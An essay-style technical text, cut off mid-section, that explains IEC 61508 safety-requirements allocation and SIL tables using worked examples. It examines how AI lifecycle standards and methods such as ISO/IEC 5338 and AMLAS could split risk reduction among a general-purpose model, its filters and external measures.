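# Allocating safety requirements among the AI model, system-level safeguards and external risk reduction

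## How IEC 61508 divides risk reduction among protective measures

Safety requirements allocation is the step in safety engineering where engineers divide a needed reduction in risk among specific protective measures, such as an automatic shutdown, a relief valve, or a fence that keeps people at a distance. By then they have estimated how often something dangerous would happen in a plant without protection, and someone has decided how often is acceptable. The measures must together make up the difference. The allocation sets which measure acts against which danger and how much each must reduce the risk. The best-known version of this step is in IEC 61508, a standard for safety systems built from electrical and programmable components, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998.

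Developers and operators of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, also have to divide risk reduction among several measures. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. An operator can filter the model's inputs and outputs, and limit who uses it and with which tools. Other parties, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, provide some of the protection. Judging whether the plant engineer's method could work here requires knowing it in some detail, including the gap IEC left in it.

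### The standard and its terms

IEC 61508 grew out of a long argument about whether to trust software with safety. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes how plants ran their safety logic on electromechanical relays before the 1980s. Many automation and safety engineers distrusted the programmable controllers that came next, because a software fault could go unnoticed for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it, and a routine update could introduce a new one. But the controllers offered better diagnostics, and relay logic could hardly scale to larger and more complex operations. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998) gave industry general principles for using programmable controllers, and a second edition replaced it in 2010.

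IEC 61508 has seven parts. The first four are mandatory for anyone who claims conformity, and the last three are guidance. Clause 7.6 of part 1 covers allocation. Several industries have their own standards derived from IEC 61508, such as IEC 61511 for process plants, and Lundteigen notes that manufacturers of safety equipment now work with IEC 61508 itself more often than plant owners do.

The method starts from the *equipment under control*, the plant, machine or process whose hazards the protective measures guard against. As rules of thumb, Lundteigen excludes safety systems from it, because engineers add them only after assessing the hazards, and advises against drawing its boundary too narrowly. A ship's propeller alone is too small a unit to analyse, since much of the risk comes from its interaction with the engine. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport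 Sector*, applies the term much more broadly, to the flow of traffic along a road or of aircraft through a portion of airspace. He argues that the definition permits this, and that the essential property of the equipment under control is that it is inherently hazardous.

A *hazardous event* is an event that may lead to an accident unless something stops it. Lundteigen's example is a washing machine door opening while the drum is turning. The drum and the water are always hazards, but they harm nobody until somebody opens the door. The risk of a hazardous event combines its frequency with its consequences. As a reference point, engineers first estimate this risk as though no protective measure existed. They then compare this estimate with the *tolerable risk*, the level of risk accepted in a given context. Authorities, companies or society set this level, depending on the sector.

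The *necessary risk reduction* is the gap between the risk without protective measures and the tolerable risk. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2.SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods*, describe it as a minimum. They also present the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, under which risks between the intolerable and the broadly acceptable are tolerable only on certain conditions. An owner who has just reached the limit of tolerable risk may therefore need to reduce the risk further.

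A *safety function* is something a measure must do to reach or keep a safe state with respect to one hazardous event: close this valve when the pressure passes that value. A *demand* is an occasion on which the measure has to act. The share of demands on which it fails is its *failure fraction*, and the inverse of that is the *risk reduction factor*:

$$\text{event rate} = \text{demand rate} \times \text{failure fraction}, \qquad \text{risk reduction factor} = \frac{1}{\text{failure fraction}}$$

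Lundteigen gives the example of a function with a failure fraction of 0.005, which means it may fail on no more than one demand in 200. With one demand a year, the hazardous event would happen at most once every 200 years on average.

The *safety integrity level*, or SIL, comes last. It is one of four grades, each corresponding to a band of target failure measures. A SIL belongs to a safety function. Fowler points to a note in the standard's definitions stating that it is not a property of any system or component, although certification companies issue SIL certificates for products. The same controller can serve a function that needs SIL 1 in one plant and a function that needs SIL 2 in another.

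Fowler also draws out a consequence of these definitions that is easy to miss. Suppose the safety functions never failed at all. Some risk would remain, because there are hazardous situations that they cannot fully deal with even when they work exactly as designed. Real functions then fall short of this ideal in two ways. They may fail to act, and they may act wrongly, at the wrong time or under the wrong conditions, which creates a danger that was not there before. In his notation

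$$\delta R_{\text{act}} = \delta R_{\text{max}} - \delta R_{\text{l}} - \delta R_{\text{c}}$$

where $\delta R_{\text{act}}$ is the reduction actually achieved, $\delta R_{\text{max}}$ the reduction a failure-free set of functions would achieve, $\delta R_{\text{l}}$ the part lost when functions do not act and $\delta R_{\text{c}}$ the new risk from functions that misbehave. So nobody can tell from a reliability figure alone whether the risk has become tolerable. They also have to know what the measure would accomplish if it worked every time. Fowler's complaint about rail and air traffic management is that safety practice there has studied the reliability of protective systems closely and their capacity to reduce risk much less. In the arithmetic of allocation he folds everything into a single number: the failure fraction of a function has to cover total loss, ineffectiveness in particular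 circumstances and corrupt behaviour together.

### From concept to allocation

IEC 61508 divides the life of a safety system into sixteen phases, from concept to decommissioning, and allocating safety requirements is the fifth. The plant owner is responsible for all of them, though Lundteigen notes that owners often contract the first twelve to an engineering company. Fowler illustrates the early phases with a busy road that pedestrians need to cross, a helpful example because it involves no obvious machine.

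In the concept phase, engineers gather information about the equipment, its control system and its surroundings. Fowler treats road traffic as the equipment under control because vehicles endanger pedestrians and not the other way round. Pedestrians are part of the environment, along with the weather, the speed limit and any nearby school. Drivers' inclination to obey signals and avoid hitting people already serves as a kind of control system. This may be enough protection on a quiet road, but it becomes much less effective as the road gets busier.

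The scope phase defines what the analysis will cover. For the crossing, the scope could be limited to a designated stretch of road and exclude collisions between vehicles.

The third phase is hazard and risk analysis. Part 1 of IEC's final draft (1997), which sets out the phases and the allocation clause in full, requires analysts to identify the hazardous events under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults and foreseeable misuse. They must trace the sequences leading to each event and estimate its likelihood and consequences. They must also consider whether they can eliminate the hazard. IEC treats this as of primary importance, although the standard does not cover the methods for doing it. IEC added a requirement in 2010 to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions.

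The team must maintain the analysis after this phase, until the plant closes, because later design work can reveal new routes to an accident. IEC gives the example of a plant with a safety-related valve, for which the analysts have listed two dangerous sequences: the valve fails closed, or it fails open. Someone later examines the detailed design of the controller and discovers that the valve can also oscillate, which adds a third. The team must also document its assumptions, the estimated demand and failure rates, and how much risk reduction it credits to any operating restrictions or human intervention.

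In the fourth phase, engineers turn these findings into requirements. They define an overall safety function for each hazardous event without specifying the technology. For the crossing hazard, Fowler's function is to separate pedestrians and moving traffic in time or space, which signals or a footbridge could do. Engineers also specify how much the function must reduce risk. The 2010 edition allows them to express this as either a risk reduction or a tolerable rate for the hazardous event. Fowler thinks the rate is more practical in transport, where it is hard to estimate the risk of a system with all its protections removed.

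In this phase, IEC 61508 limits how reliable a plant owner can claim the ordinary control system is. This system runs the process from day to day, and its failures place demands on the protective measures, so a low claimed failure rate makes the necessary risk reduction look smaller. The owner cannot claim a rate below $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour, about one in eleven years, without designating the control system as safety-related and building it to the corresponding SIL. Even a higher claimed rate needs support from operating experience in a similar application, a recognised reliability analysis or an industry database, and the control system has to be separate from the measures that protect against its failures.

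### Clause 7.6, step by step

Under the 1997 text of IEC 61508, engineers first specify the measures they will use to achieve the required safety. These may be electronic systems, safety systems of another technology, or facilities outside the system. Before assigning risk reduction to any of them, the engineers must consider the skills and resources that will be available over the whole life of the plant. IEC notes that people often underestimate the full implications of complex technology, which requires more competence at every stage from specification to maintenance, and that a simpler solution may work equally well. It is therefore unwise to assign a large share of the risk reduction to a measure that nobody on site can maintain.

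The engineers must then assign every safety function, together with the risk reduction it must deliver, to one or more of the named measures. They first account for what the non-electronic and external measures achieve, and the electronic systems must supply the rest. IEC expects that the larger the total reduction, the more likely the engineers are to spread the function over several systems.

If the sum falls short of the target, the engineers have to change the architecture and allocate again. They might add a measure, replace one or redesign the process so that demands occur less often. The clause has no provision for relaxing the target instead.

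IEC 61508 gives little guidance on the calculation itself. It requires engineers to use "appropriate techniques for the combination of probabilities", wording that is unchanged in the 2010 edition. Fowler calls this "less than helpful" because nobody has chosen the technology at this stage, so there is no technical basis for giving one system a factor of 10 and another a factor of 100. The objection is fair, but iteration makes it less serious, since the first split can be a guess that later design work corrects. Engineers usually multiply the factors, which is valid only when the measures fail independently of one another, and the clause lists conditions for treating them as independent.

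Once the allocation has progressed far enough, the engineers specify whether demands on each electronic safety function are rare or frequent and read its safety integrity level (SIL) from a table. If several functions share hardware or software and the engineers cannot show that the functions are sufficiently independent, the shared parts must meet the requirements of the highest SIL among those functions.

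The clause's final requirement is to document the results, along with the assumptions and justifications behind them. Staff need the written assumptions to check the risk analysis during operation, when they log each demand on the electronic systems, its cause and how the systems performed. IEC includes a model procedure in which staff compare these logs with the predicted demand and failure rates, and revise the risk analysis if the actual rates are worse.

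### The integrity levels and the floor

IEC 61508 has two SIL tables because some protective functions sit idle for years before they have to act, while others act often or all the time. Lundteigen puts the boundary at one demand a year. A function with fewer demands operates in low demand mode, and a function with one or more a year operates in high demand mode. A function that runs as part of normal operation is in continuous mode.

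For low demand, the measure is the fraction of demands on which the safety function fails. The bands are the same in IEC's 1997 text and the 2010 edition, and the right-hand column below gives their reciprocals.

| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ≥ 10⁻⁵ to < 10⁻⁴ | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 |
| 3 | ≥ 10⁻⁴ to < 10⁻³ | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
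| 2 | ≥ 10⁻³ to < 10⁻² | more than 100, up to 1,000 |
| 1 | ≥ 10⁻² to < 10⁻¹ | more than 10, up to 100 |

For high demand or continuous operation, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures. A failure fraction is of little use here because a function that has failed will meet its next demand almost at once. The years in the right-hand column are converted from hours, at 8,760 hours a year.

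| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ≥ 10⁻⁹ to < 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | ≥ 10⁻⁸ to < 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | ≥ 10⁻⁷ to < 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | ≥ 10⁻⁶ to < 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

For a system that must run for a fixed period without repair, engineers also divide the probability of failure they can accept over the whole mission by its length in hours, which gives an hourly failure rate. If they can accept a probability of 0.001 over 1,000 hours (illustrative numbers), the rate is $10^{-6}$ per hour and the function needs SIL 1.

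Under IEC 61508, no single electronic system may have a failure target below $10^{-5}$ on demand or $10^{-9}$ per hour, the lower limits of SIL 4. IEC judges that relatively complex systems cannot currently do better, although simpler designs may. An allocation that needs its electronics to reduce risk by more than a factor of 100,000 must therefore use at least two sufficiently independent systems. It may rely on a single SIL 4 system only if analysis and testing explicitly demonstrate that the system meets its target, or if there is extensive operating experience with the components in a similar environment and sufficient hardware failure data. According to Lundteigen, some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, while railway signalling depends on it for many functions because there are few other ways to reduce the risk.

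The failure rates in the tables are targets rather than predictions. A SIL 3 function, for example, is meant to fail less than once in a thousand demands. Engineers can check these targets numerically only in part. They can calculate reliability for random hardware failures, because components wear out at recorded rates. Systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design or software, generally have no probability that anyone can calculate. For these, the SIL sets how rigorous the methods, tools and procedures must be. If engineers meet every requirement for that level, they may then claim to have achieved the target failure measure. For software, the number in the table therefore rests on the judgement that careful enough work tends to produce reliable enough code. This convention is based on experience in industry and does not automatically carry over to a technology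 that people build in another way.

### A pressure vessel

A small example shows how the pieces fit. All the numbers in it are illustrative. A vessel in a chemical plant can burst if the pressure inside rises too far, and the hazardous event is overpressure. The plant's records suggest that the ordinary control system would let this happen 0.5 times a year, or once in two years. Without protection, assume that every overpressure bursts the vessel and injures someone. The owner can tolerate such an injury 0.00001 times a year. The necessary risk reduction is

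$$\frac{0.5}{0.00001} = 50{,}000$$

Three measures are available. A mechanical relief valve vents the vessel and fails on one demand in 100, a factor of 100. A rule that keeps people away from the area means that somebody is nearby only a tenth of the time, a factor of 10. The third measure is an electronic shutdown, which senses the pressure and cuts off the feed, and its share is whatever the other two leave:

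$$\frac{50{,}000}{100 \times 10} = 50$$

To reduce risk by a factor of 50, the shutdown function must fail on no more than 2% of demands. Demands come less than once a year, so the low demand table applies, and the function needs SIL 1.

Without the valve, but with the same vessel, process and target, the shutdown must reduce risk by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail on at most 0.0002 of demands and must meet SIL 3. The electronics are the same, but the engineers must now follow far stricter rules for hardware, software and procedures. A few other variations, also illustrative, show how much the shutdown's requirement depends on the risk reduction credited to the other measures.

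| Case | Credit for the valve | Credit for keeping people away | Factor left for the shutdown | Failure fraction allowed | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All measures count | 100 | 10 | 50 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Valve sticks on 1 demand in 20 | 20 | 10 | 250 | 0.004 | 2 |
| People are always nearby | 100 | none | 500 | 0.002 | 2 |
| No valve | none | 10 | 5,000 | 0.0002 | 3 |
| Shutdown alone | none | none | 50,000 | 0.00002 | 4 |

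Engineers can discover a case like the second row from an operating log. If tests show that the valve sticks five times as often as they assumed, the shutdown they installed no longer suffices, and they have to start the allocation again. The last row is within the floor, but the extra conditions for a single SIL 4 system apply to it. If the target were ten times stricter, the shutdown alone would need a factor of 500,000, which is more than engineers may claim for any single system, so they would have to change the architecture.

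Keeping people away, the measure in the third row, does not protect the vessel. With all three measures in place it still bursts $0.5 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0001$ times a year, or once in 10,000 years, and the injury target is met only because the area is usually empty. If the owner had set the target for the burst itself, for example because the contents would harm a river, the credit of 10 for keeping people away would not apply and the shutdown would need SIL 2. Each credit is for one measure against one specified harm, so engineers cannot copy it from one row of an allocation to another without checking that it still applies.

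### Measures that count but have no specification

The valve and the empty area together supply a factor of 1,000 of the 50,000-fold risk reduction in the first row of the table, or three of the 4.7 orders of magnitude. The standard contains almost nothing about these measures, despite their large contribution.

The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 divided protective measures other than electronic safety systems into two categories. "Other technology safety-related systems" worked by hydraulic, pneumatic or similar means, as a relief valve does. "External risk reduction facilities" covered the rest, which would include keeping people at a distance. Each category had its own lifecycle phase and clause. The 2010 edition merged the two under the name "other risk reduction measures" throughout the text. IEC's marked-up comparison of the two editions (2010) shows the change in the statement of scope,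 and clause 7.12, formerly about external facilities, is now titled "Other risk reduction measures – specification and realisation". The merger simplified the vocabulary but removed a distinction that has some use outside process plants, between a protective device that is not electronic and a protection that is not part of the system at all.

Both editions include these measures because engineers can't work out how much risk reduction the electronic system must deliver without first subtracting what everything else delivers. The standard gives little guidance on the other measures beyond that. IEC's 1997 text in effect states only that the standard does not cover how to meet the requirements for an external facility, with a note that the phase is included for completeness. A similar note in the clause on allocation says that the standard does not consider in detail how to allocate integrity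 requirements to such measures. Fowler reads the 2010 edition as deliberately giving them no SIL and no target failure measure, and he expects that some transport applications will need an equivalent.

The asymmetry arises because IEC 61508 is a standard for electronic systems, and other standards cover valves. This works tolerably well in a mature industry, where valve makers have failure data and inspectors know what a blocked valve looks like. But IEC 61508 doesn't help an engineer who credits a measure with reducing risk by a factor of 10 decide whether that figure is right. If the credit is too high, the calculation gives the shutdown a lower SIL than it should have.

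A few obligations do apply to these measures. The documentation duty covers any assumption behind the risk reduction credited to them. IEC also requires those planning maintenance of the electronic systems to agree the plan with those who will be responsible for the external facilities. It warns that an unnoticed fault in such a facility may become apparent only when the facility fails to respond to a demand. These rules work only if the facility has an owner and the plant's engineers know who it is.

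### The third edition

IEC has been preparing a third edition for several years. Its draft (2025), sent to the national committees for a vote that February, keeps the same allocation structure. Clauses 7.6 and 7.12 keep their 2010 titles, and the floor remains at $10^{-5}$ on demand and $10^{-9}$ per hour. The listed changes include new independence requirements for the people who verify and assess the work, a clearer separation between the SIL a function requires and the capability its components have achieved, and a clarification of how far the series covers artificial intelligence.

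The final vote on the third edition of IEC 61508-1 (IEC, 2026) closed on 13 November 2026. After the vote, IEC's catalogue still listed the new edition as in development and the 2010 edition as the published one, although the description of the new edition's scope already used the number IEC 61508-1:2026. An earlier listing had given a publication date of 7 September 2026, but the new edition was not published by then.

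## Whether AI lifecycle standards contain an allocation step

IEC 61508 has a separate phase for allocation. The best-known AI lifecycles have no phase with that name. The OECD's lifecycle omits the step, but ISO/IEC 5338, the international standard for AI lifecycle processes, incorporates it by reference from systems engineering. This version requires less than clause 7.6 of IEC 61508. Engineers who follow it must assign requirements to the parts of a system, but they need not state how much each part reduces a risk or count any protection outside the system.

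### What the lifecycles list

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, included a lifecycle in its AI recommendation in 2019 and revised it in 2024. The phases are now to plan and design the system, collect and process data, build models or adapt existing ones, test and validate, deploy, operate and monitor, and retire. They can overlap and repeat. Planning and design comes closest to allocation because it includes setting out the system's requirements, but it doesn't include assigning them to the model, safeguards or external measures. The recommendation separately asks everyone with an active role in the lifecycle to manage risk according to their role and ability to act. This divides the responsibility but doesn't require anyone to check that their combined efforts are sufficient. The lack of engineering tasks is unsurprising, since the OECD was writing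 for governments.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), or ISO/IEC 5338, is much more detailed. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024). The standard prescribes no particular lifecycle, but it gives an example whose stages are inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation, re-evaluation, and retirement. Most of the standard describes 33 processes that can take place during those stages.

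| Group | Processes in ISO/IEC 5338 |
|---|---|
| Agreements | acquisition; supply |
| Organisation | management of the life cycle model, infrastructure, portfolio, human resources, quality and knowledge |
| Technical management | project planning; project assessment and control; decision management; risk management; configuration management; information management; measurement; quality assurance |
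| Technical | business or mission analysis; stakeholder needs and requirements; system requirements; system architecture; design; system analysis; knowledge acquisition; AI data engineering; implementation; integration; verification; transition; validation; continuous validation; operation; maintenance; disposal |

Safety comes up in several of these. Under system requirements, ISO/IEC 5338 says engineers should consider how often the model must be correct and on what inputs. Its example is a model that tells cats from dogs in 90% of daytime photographs showing the whole animal. Engineers should also consider how the system will deal with unexpected behaviour, perhaps through fixed rules added around the model. The risk management process includes examples of such rules: a climate control system must not heat beyond a dangerous temperature, and a car must not open its boot at high speed even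 if the driver seems to have asked for it. If the system is safety-related, the organisation must keep an audit trail and consider measuring the probability of wrong outputs.

The cat-and-dog requirement assigns a component a figure of 90%, but nobody derived that figure from a hazard or knows how the rest of the system handles the other 10%. A rule that caps the temperature is closer to a safety function, but ISO/IEC 5338 has no step for deciding whether the cap or the model should meet the requirement. That decision belongs to architecture and design, for which the standard has almost no text of its own.

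### What ISO/IEC 5338 inherits

The clauses on architecture and design each consist of essentially one sentence, which applies the purpose, outcomes, activities and tasks of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the general standard for systems engineering. This matters because an organisation that claims conformity with ISO/IEC 5338 must carry out every process, activity and task, or justify and document leaving one out.

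*Architecture Definition* (Martin, 2015), a presentation for systems engineers, describes those tasks. Under the 2008 edition of 15288, engineers divided the system's functions among its elements, derived requirements for each element from that division, and decided which requirements to give to the human operators. A 2014 draft of the next edition separated architecture from design, partly so that one architecture could serve several designs. The draft included the task to "partition, align and allocate requirements to architectural entities and system elements". The 2023 edition, which ISO/IEC 5338 cites, keeps architecture and design as separate processes (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2023).

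*System Architecture*, a practical guide by Faisandier, Roedler and Adcock, describes engineers moving back and forth between what the system must do and which physical or software elements will do it, because each choice of technology creates new functions and therefore new requirements. The engineers keep matrices that trace requirements to elements to see what a later change would affect. In NASA's version of the process, the requirements allocated to an element become its top-level requirements, and the process repeats one level down. A team could apply this process to an AI product, then to its output filter, and then to one classifier inside the filter.

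ISO/IEC 5338 does contain an allocation step. The standard adds three AI-specific processes to those of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 and comments on many of the others, but it adds nothing to architecture and design, so engineers get no advice on how assigning a requirement to a learned component differs from assigning one to a conventional component such as a pump. Other parts of the standard describe large differences: training produces the model's behaviour indirectly, the data it meets in use can drift away from the data it learned from, and several deployed copies of the same configuration can behave differently.

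### Requirements without amounts

A team can assign a requirement to a component without specifying how much risk reduction it must provide. Under 15288, for example, a team can require an output filter to block instructions for making nerve agents. Under IEC 61508, the team would also have to set the fraction of cases in which the filter may fail and show that all the measures together reach the tolerable risk. 15288 does not prevent a team from doing the same, and systems engineers routinely divide numerical budgets among components.

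Safety is harder to divide among a system's elements than weight is. Faisandier and colleagues distinguish properties that add up, such as weight, from properties that depend on how the elements work together, such as safety. If each of ten parts meets its weight limit, the whole meets the combined limit. Two filters that each stop 90% of harmful answers may stop 99% together, or barely more than 90% if they miss the same ones. A team can therefore allocate requirements correctly under 15288 and still not know whether the system is safe enough.

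Protection outside the system gets even less attention. The architecture tasks in 15288 include setting the system's boundary and defining its interfaces with external entities. Martin also describes architectures that span several separately managed and operated systems, so engineers could in principle define one that includes a company that screens DNA orders. But this would be optional, whereas clause 7.6 requires it.

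### From a vehicle to a neural network

Two methods from machine-learning safety specify what the lifecycles leave vague. Both derive requirements for a learned component from safety requirements on a larger system.

Researchers at the University of York published the first, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), in 2021. It is a method for building a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Its stages are scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. In the scoping stage, engineers start with the whole system's safety requirements, its architecture and a description of where it will operate. They state which of the safety requirements fall to the learned component, then translate those into requirements on the model, typically for performance and robustness.

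ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, applies the same handover within the car industry's existing standards. Carmakers use ISO 26262, their derivative of IEC 61508, for electronic faults and ISO 21448 for harm that occurs without a fault, such as when fog obscures a camera's view. Work under these two standards produces the safety requirements for the AI system, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers how engineers refine them and collect evidence that the system meets them.

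AMLAS works in any industry and does not prescribe the form of the incoming requirement. In a car, the requirement can come with an automotive safety integrity level, one of four grades based on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver or others could avoid the harm. The grade mainly sets how rigorous the work must be. Neither method gives engineers a formula for the learned component's share, so they depend on the safety analysis of the whole system to determine it.

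Pedestrian detection, which York's guidance also uses as an example, shows how the handover works. The numbers here are illustrative. A self-driving car must not hit a pedestrian on a crossing where the speed limit is 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. On a wet road it brakes at 4 m/s² after a delay of half a second, so its stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 13.9 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 4} \approx 31 \text{ metres}$$

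The engineers require the perception system to report any pedestrian on or near the crossing by the time the car is 35 metres away, which includes a small margin. This requirement isn't specific to neural networks, and a laser scanner might meet it too.

The engineers also need a failure fraction. Suppose the car may miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000, and that a radar with its own processing misses one in 100. If the radar and the camera system fail independently, the camera system may miss

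$$\frac{0.00001}{0.01} = 0.001$$

or one pedestrian in 1,000. If the carmaker drops the radar to save money, the camera system may miss only one in 100,000, although nobody has touched the network.

The engineers have to do this before they can write a requirement for the network itself, which receives single frames. Suppose the camera can first make out a pedestrian at 50 metres. The car takes about 1.1 seconds to cover the next 15 metres, so at ten frames a second the network receives about ten frames. If one sighting were enough and misses were independent from frame to frame, a network that missed half of all pedestrians in each frame would miss only one in 1,024 over ten frames, and would just meet the target. But a network that misses a person in dark clothing in one frame will probably miss them in the next as well. So the engineers have to demand much better performance per frame,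 or test whole sequences, and add requirements for poor light, unusual postures and people partly hidden by parked cars.

Safety depends as much on the speed limit as on the network. At 70 km/h the car would need 57 metres to stop, and the camera cannot make out a pedestrian at that distance, however much the network is trained.

The lifecycles and methods differ as follows, with IEC 61508 for comparison.

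| | Assigns safety requirements to parts | Assigns amounts of risk reduction | Counts measures outside the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with little guidance |
| OECD lifecycle | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | Yes, through 15288 | Optional | Optional |
| AMLAS | Starts from the system's safety requirements and refines the learned component's share | Only if the system's requirements include them | Left to system-level work |
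| ISO/PAS 8800 | Starts from the vehicle's safety requirements and refines the AI system's share | Takes over integrity levels, which are grades of rigour | Left to vehicle-level work |

### What a known use supplies

Every step in the pedestrian example depended on knowing how the system would be used. The speed limit and the brakes determined the distance, the vehicle's design included a radar, and the crossing determined what the test data should contain. The developer of a general-purpose model does not have a specific use with known conditions, such as a speed limit, from which to derive requirements.

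In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) compared general-purpose models with automated vehicles. Designers of automated vehicles specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which they intend the vehicle to work properly. A vehicle that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. General-purpose models had no such domain, and she concluded that they had too many applications for anyone to assess their risk as a whole. She noted that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle. Khlaaf proposed assessing the risks of each intended use separately.

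She also warned against mistaking what a system should do for a safety requirement. In her example, a system requirement is that a self-driving car must get into the correct lane before a turn. A car that meets this requirement perfectly can still cause a crash by cutting in. The matching safety requirement limits how sharply a lane change may force other road users to brake, accelerate or swerve. By the same reasoning, the aim that a model should act in line with human values describes the intended product but does not identify a hazardous event, so there is nothing to allocate yet.

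Khlaaf's argument is compatible with some allocation for a general-purpose model. IEC 61508 treats each hazardous event separately, and some events are equally unwelcome in every use. For example, neither a tutoring app nor a coding assistant should give someone workable instructions for making a nerve agent. A developer can define that event without listing the model's uses, but it won't know how often people will ask for such instructions or what other measures will surround the model. A tutoring company may know every user's name and school, while the operator of an anonymous website doesn't know who its visitors are. The developer must therefore either assume a typical deployment or plan for the worst one.

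An allocation also needs a complete list of events, because its arithmetic can be correct even if it omits an event that later happens. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, particularly for frontier systems, because what these systems can do depends on prompts, tools and the products around them. Most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

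Faisandier and colleagues caution against fixing on an existing component early in a design without enough attention to its new context. They advise defining the system first and then looking for suitable parts. A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model often has to do the opposite, because it chooses among a few existing models, and the developers did not derive those models' requirements from its product.

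### Double counting and gaps

Two errors become likely when nobody writes down which measure supplies which share. The numbers in both examples are illustrative.

Suppose a product must reduce a certain kind of harmful answer by a factor of 1,000. The developer reports that its model gave such an answer on one attempt in 100, a factor of 100. The deployer buys a filter that stops nine harmful answers in ten, multiplies 100 by 10, and concludes that the product meets the target. But the developer tested the model through its own service, where the same filter was already running. Without the filter, the model gives a harmful answer on one attempt in 10. The true reduction is therefore a factor of 100, a tenth of the target, even though both companies reported their measurements accurately. An allocation with a separate row for the filter would have made the double counting easier to notice.

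The other error leaves a gap in protection. Here the model does achieve a factor of 100 on its own, and the developer expects the deployer to supply the remaining factor of 10 by monitoring accounts. The deployer does no monitoring because it assumes that the developer monitors all traffic to its models. Both companies record a total factor of 1,000, but the actual factor is 100. Careful companies can also make the opposite mistake and each build the full protection, so legitimate users face more refusals than anyone intended.

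These mistakes are more likely because, as ISO/IEC 5338 notes, separate organisations may own different stages of an AI system's lifecycle. Under the standard's supply process, a supplier negotiating with a customer should consider who will monitor the system and intervene if its performance varies in operation, so the contract could settle the monitoring question in the example above. This is only a partial remedy, because a contract binds only the parties who sign it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may have no supplier to negotiate with, and a company that screens DNA orders usually has no agreement with any AI developer.

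### Whether risk treatment is enough

Defenders of the existing standards can reply that none of this requires a separate phase. Ziosi and colleagues describe risk management as planning, identifying, analysing, evaluating and mitigating risks, with mitigation continuing until the risk is acceptable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar sequence. Under ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, an organisation's treatment plan should include the proposed actions, the people accountable for them and performance measures. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in product standards, designers first remove hazards, then add protective devices, then inform users about the remaining risks. The guide also includes precautions that users take themselves. Ziosi and colleagues sort mitigations for frontier AI into those applied to data, models, systems and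 the wider ecosystem, and these categories can include every measure an allocation would need.

The reply is right that the phase is dispensable, since a team could do everything in clause 7.6 as part of a treatment plan. A company that runs its own model in its own product may not need separate numbers for each measure either, because it can attack the complete product in tests and measure how many attacks succeed. For the measures included in the test, this is better evidence than a figure obtained by multiplying separately estimated factors.

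The reply is much weaker when the measures belong to several organisations. An ISO 31000 plan covers the risks of the organisation that writes it, and that organisation can rarely test its model together with another organisation's DNA screening. Even within one company, an end-to-end result doesn't show what to do when a single measure gets worse. If attackers learn to evade the filter, the company needs to know how much it was relying on it. ISO 31000 also counts transferring or accepting a risk as treatment, so a developer can treat its own risk by buying insurance without making anyone else safer. Ziosi and colleagues leave these options out because they don't reduce harm.

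ISO/IEC 5338 refers to ISO/IEC 23894 for AI risk management, but notes that this guidance is not intended for managing the specific risks of products with safety and security objectives. Organisations with such objectives should also consider other applicable standards. A maker of medical AI can use ISO 14971 and a carmaker can use ISO 26262, but the developer of a general-purpose model belongs to no single sector, and according to Ziosi and colleagues the existing AI risk management standards mainly address narrow systems. ISO/IEC 5338 also refers to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, but a technical report offers considerations, not requirements.

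A treatment plan could serve as an allocation if, for each hazardous event, it included the total risk reduction needed and each measure's share of that total, along with the organisation responsible for the measure and the conditions under which its share holds.

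## How much risk reduction a general-purpose model needs

An allocation divides a total that comes from two frequencies: how often a hazardous event would happen without safeguards, and how often people can tolerate it. Take a hosted model, which a company runs on its own servers, and suppose that 2,000 people a year make a serious attempt to get its help with one kind of cyberattack. Without safeguards, the model would give useful help to half of them. One in a hundred of those would then carry out an attack that would not have happened otherwise, which makes ten extra attacks a year. If the tolerable frequency is one extra attack per century, the necessary risk reduction is

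$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.01}{0.01} = 1{,}000$$

These numbers are illustrative. The developer could instead define the hazardous event as the model's helpful answer, which comes earlier and is easier to count. But measures that work after the answer, such as the victims' own security software, would then not count toward the target. Likewise, keeping people away from the pressure vessel counted toward a target for injuries but not toward one for bursts.

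### The role of the model

IEC 61508 distinguishes between the equipment under control, its ordinary control system and the protective measures. The filters and deployment controls around a hosted model are clearly protective measures, but the model itself could have any of the three roles.

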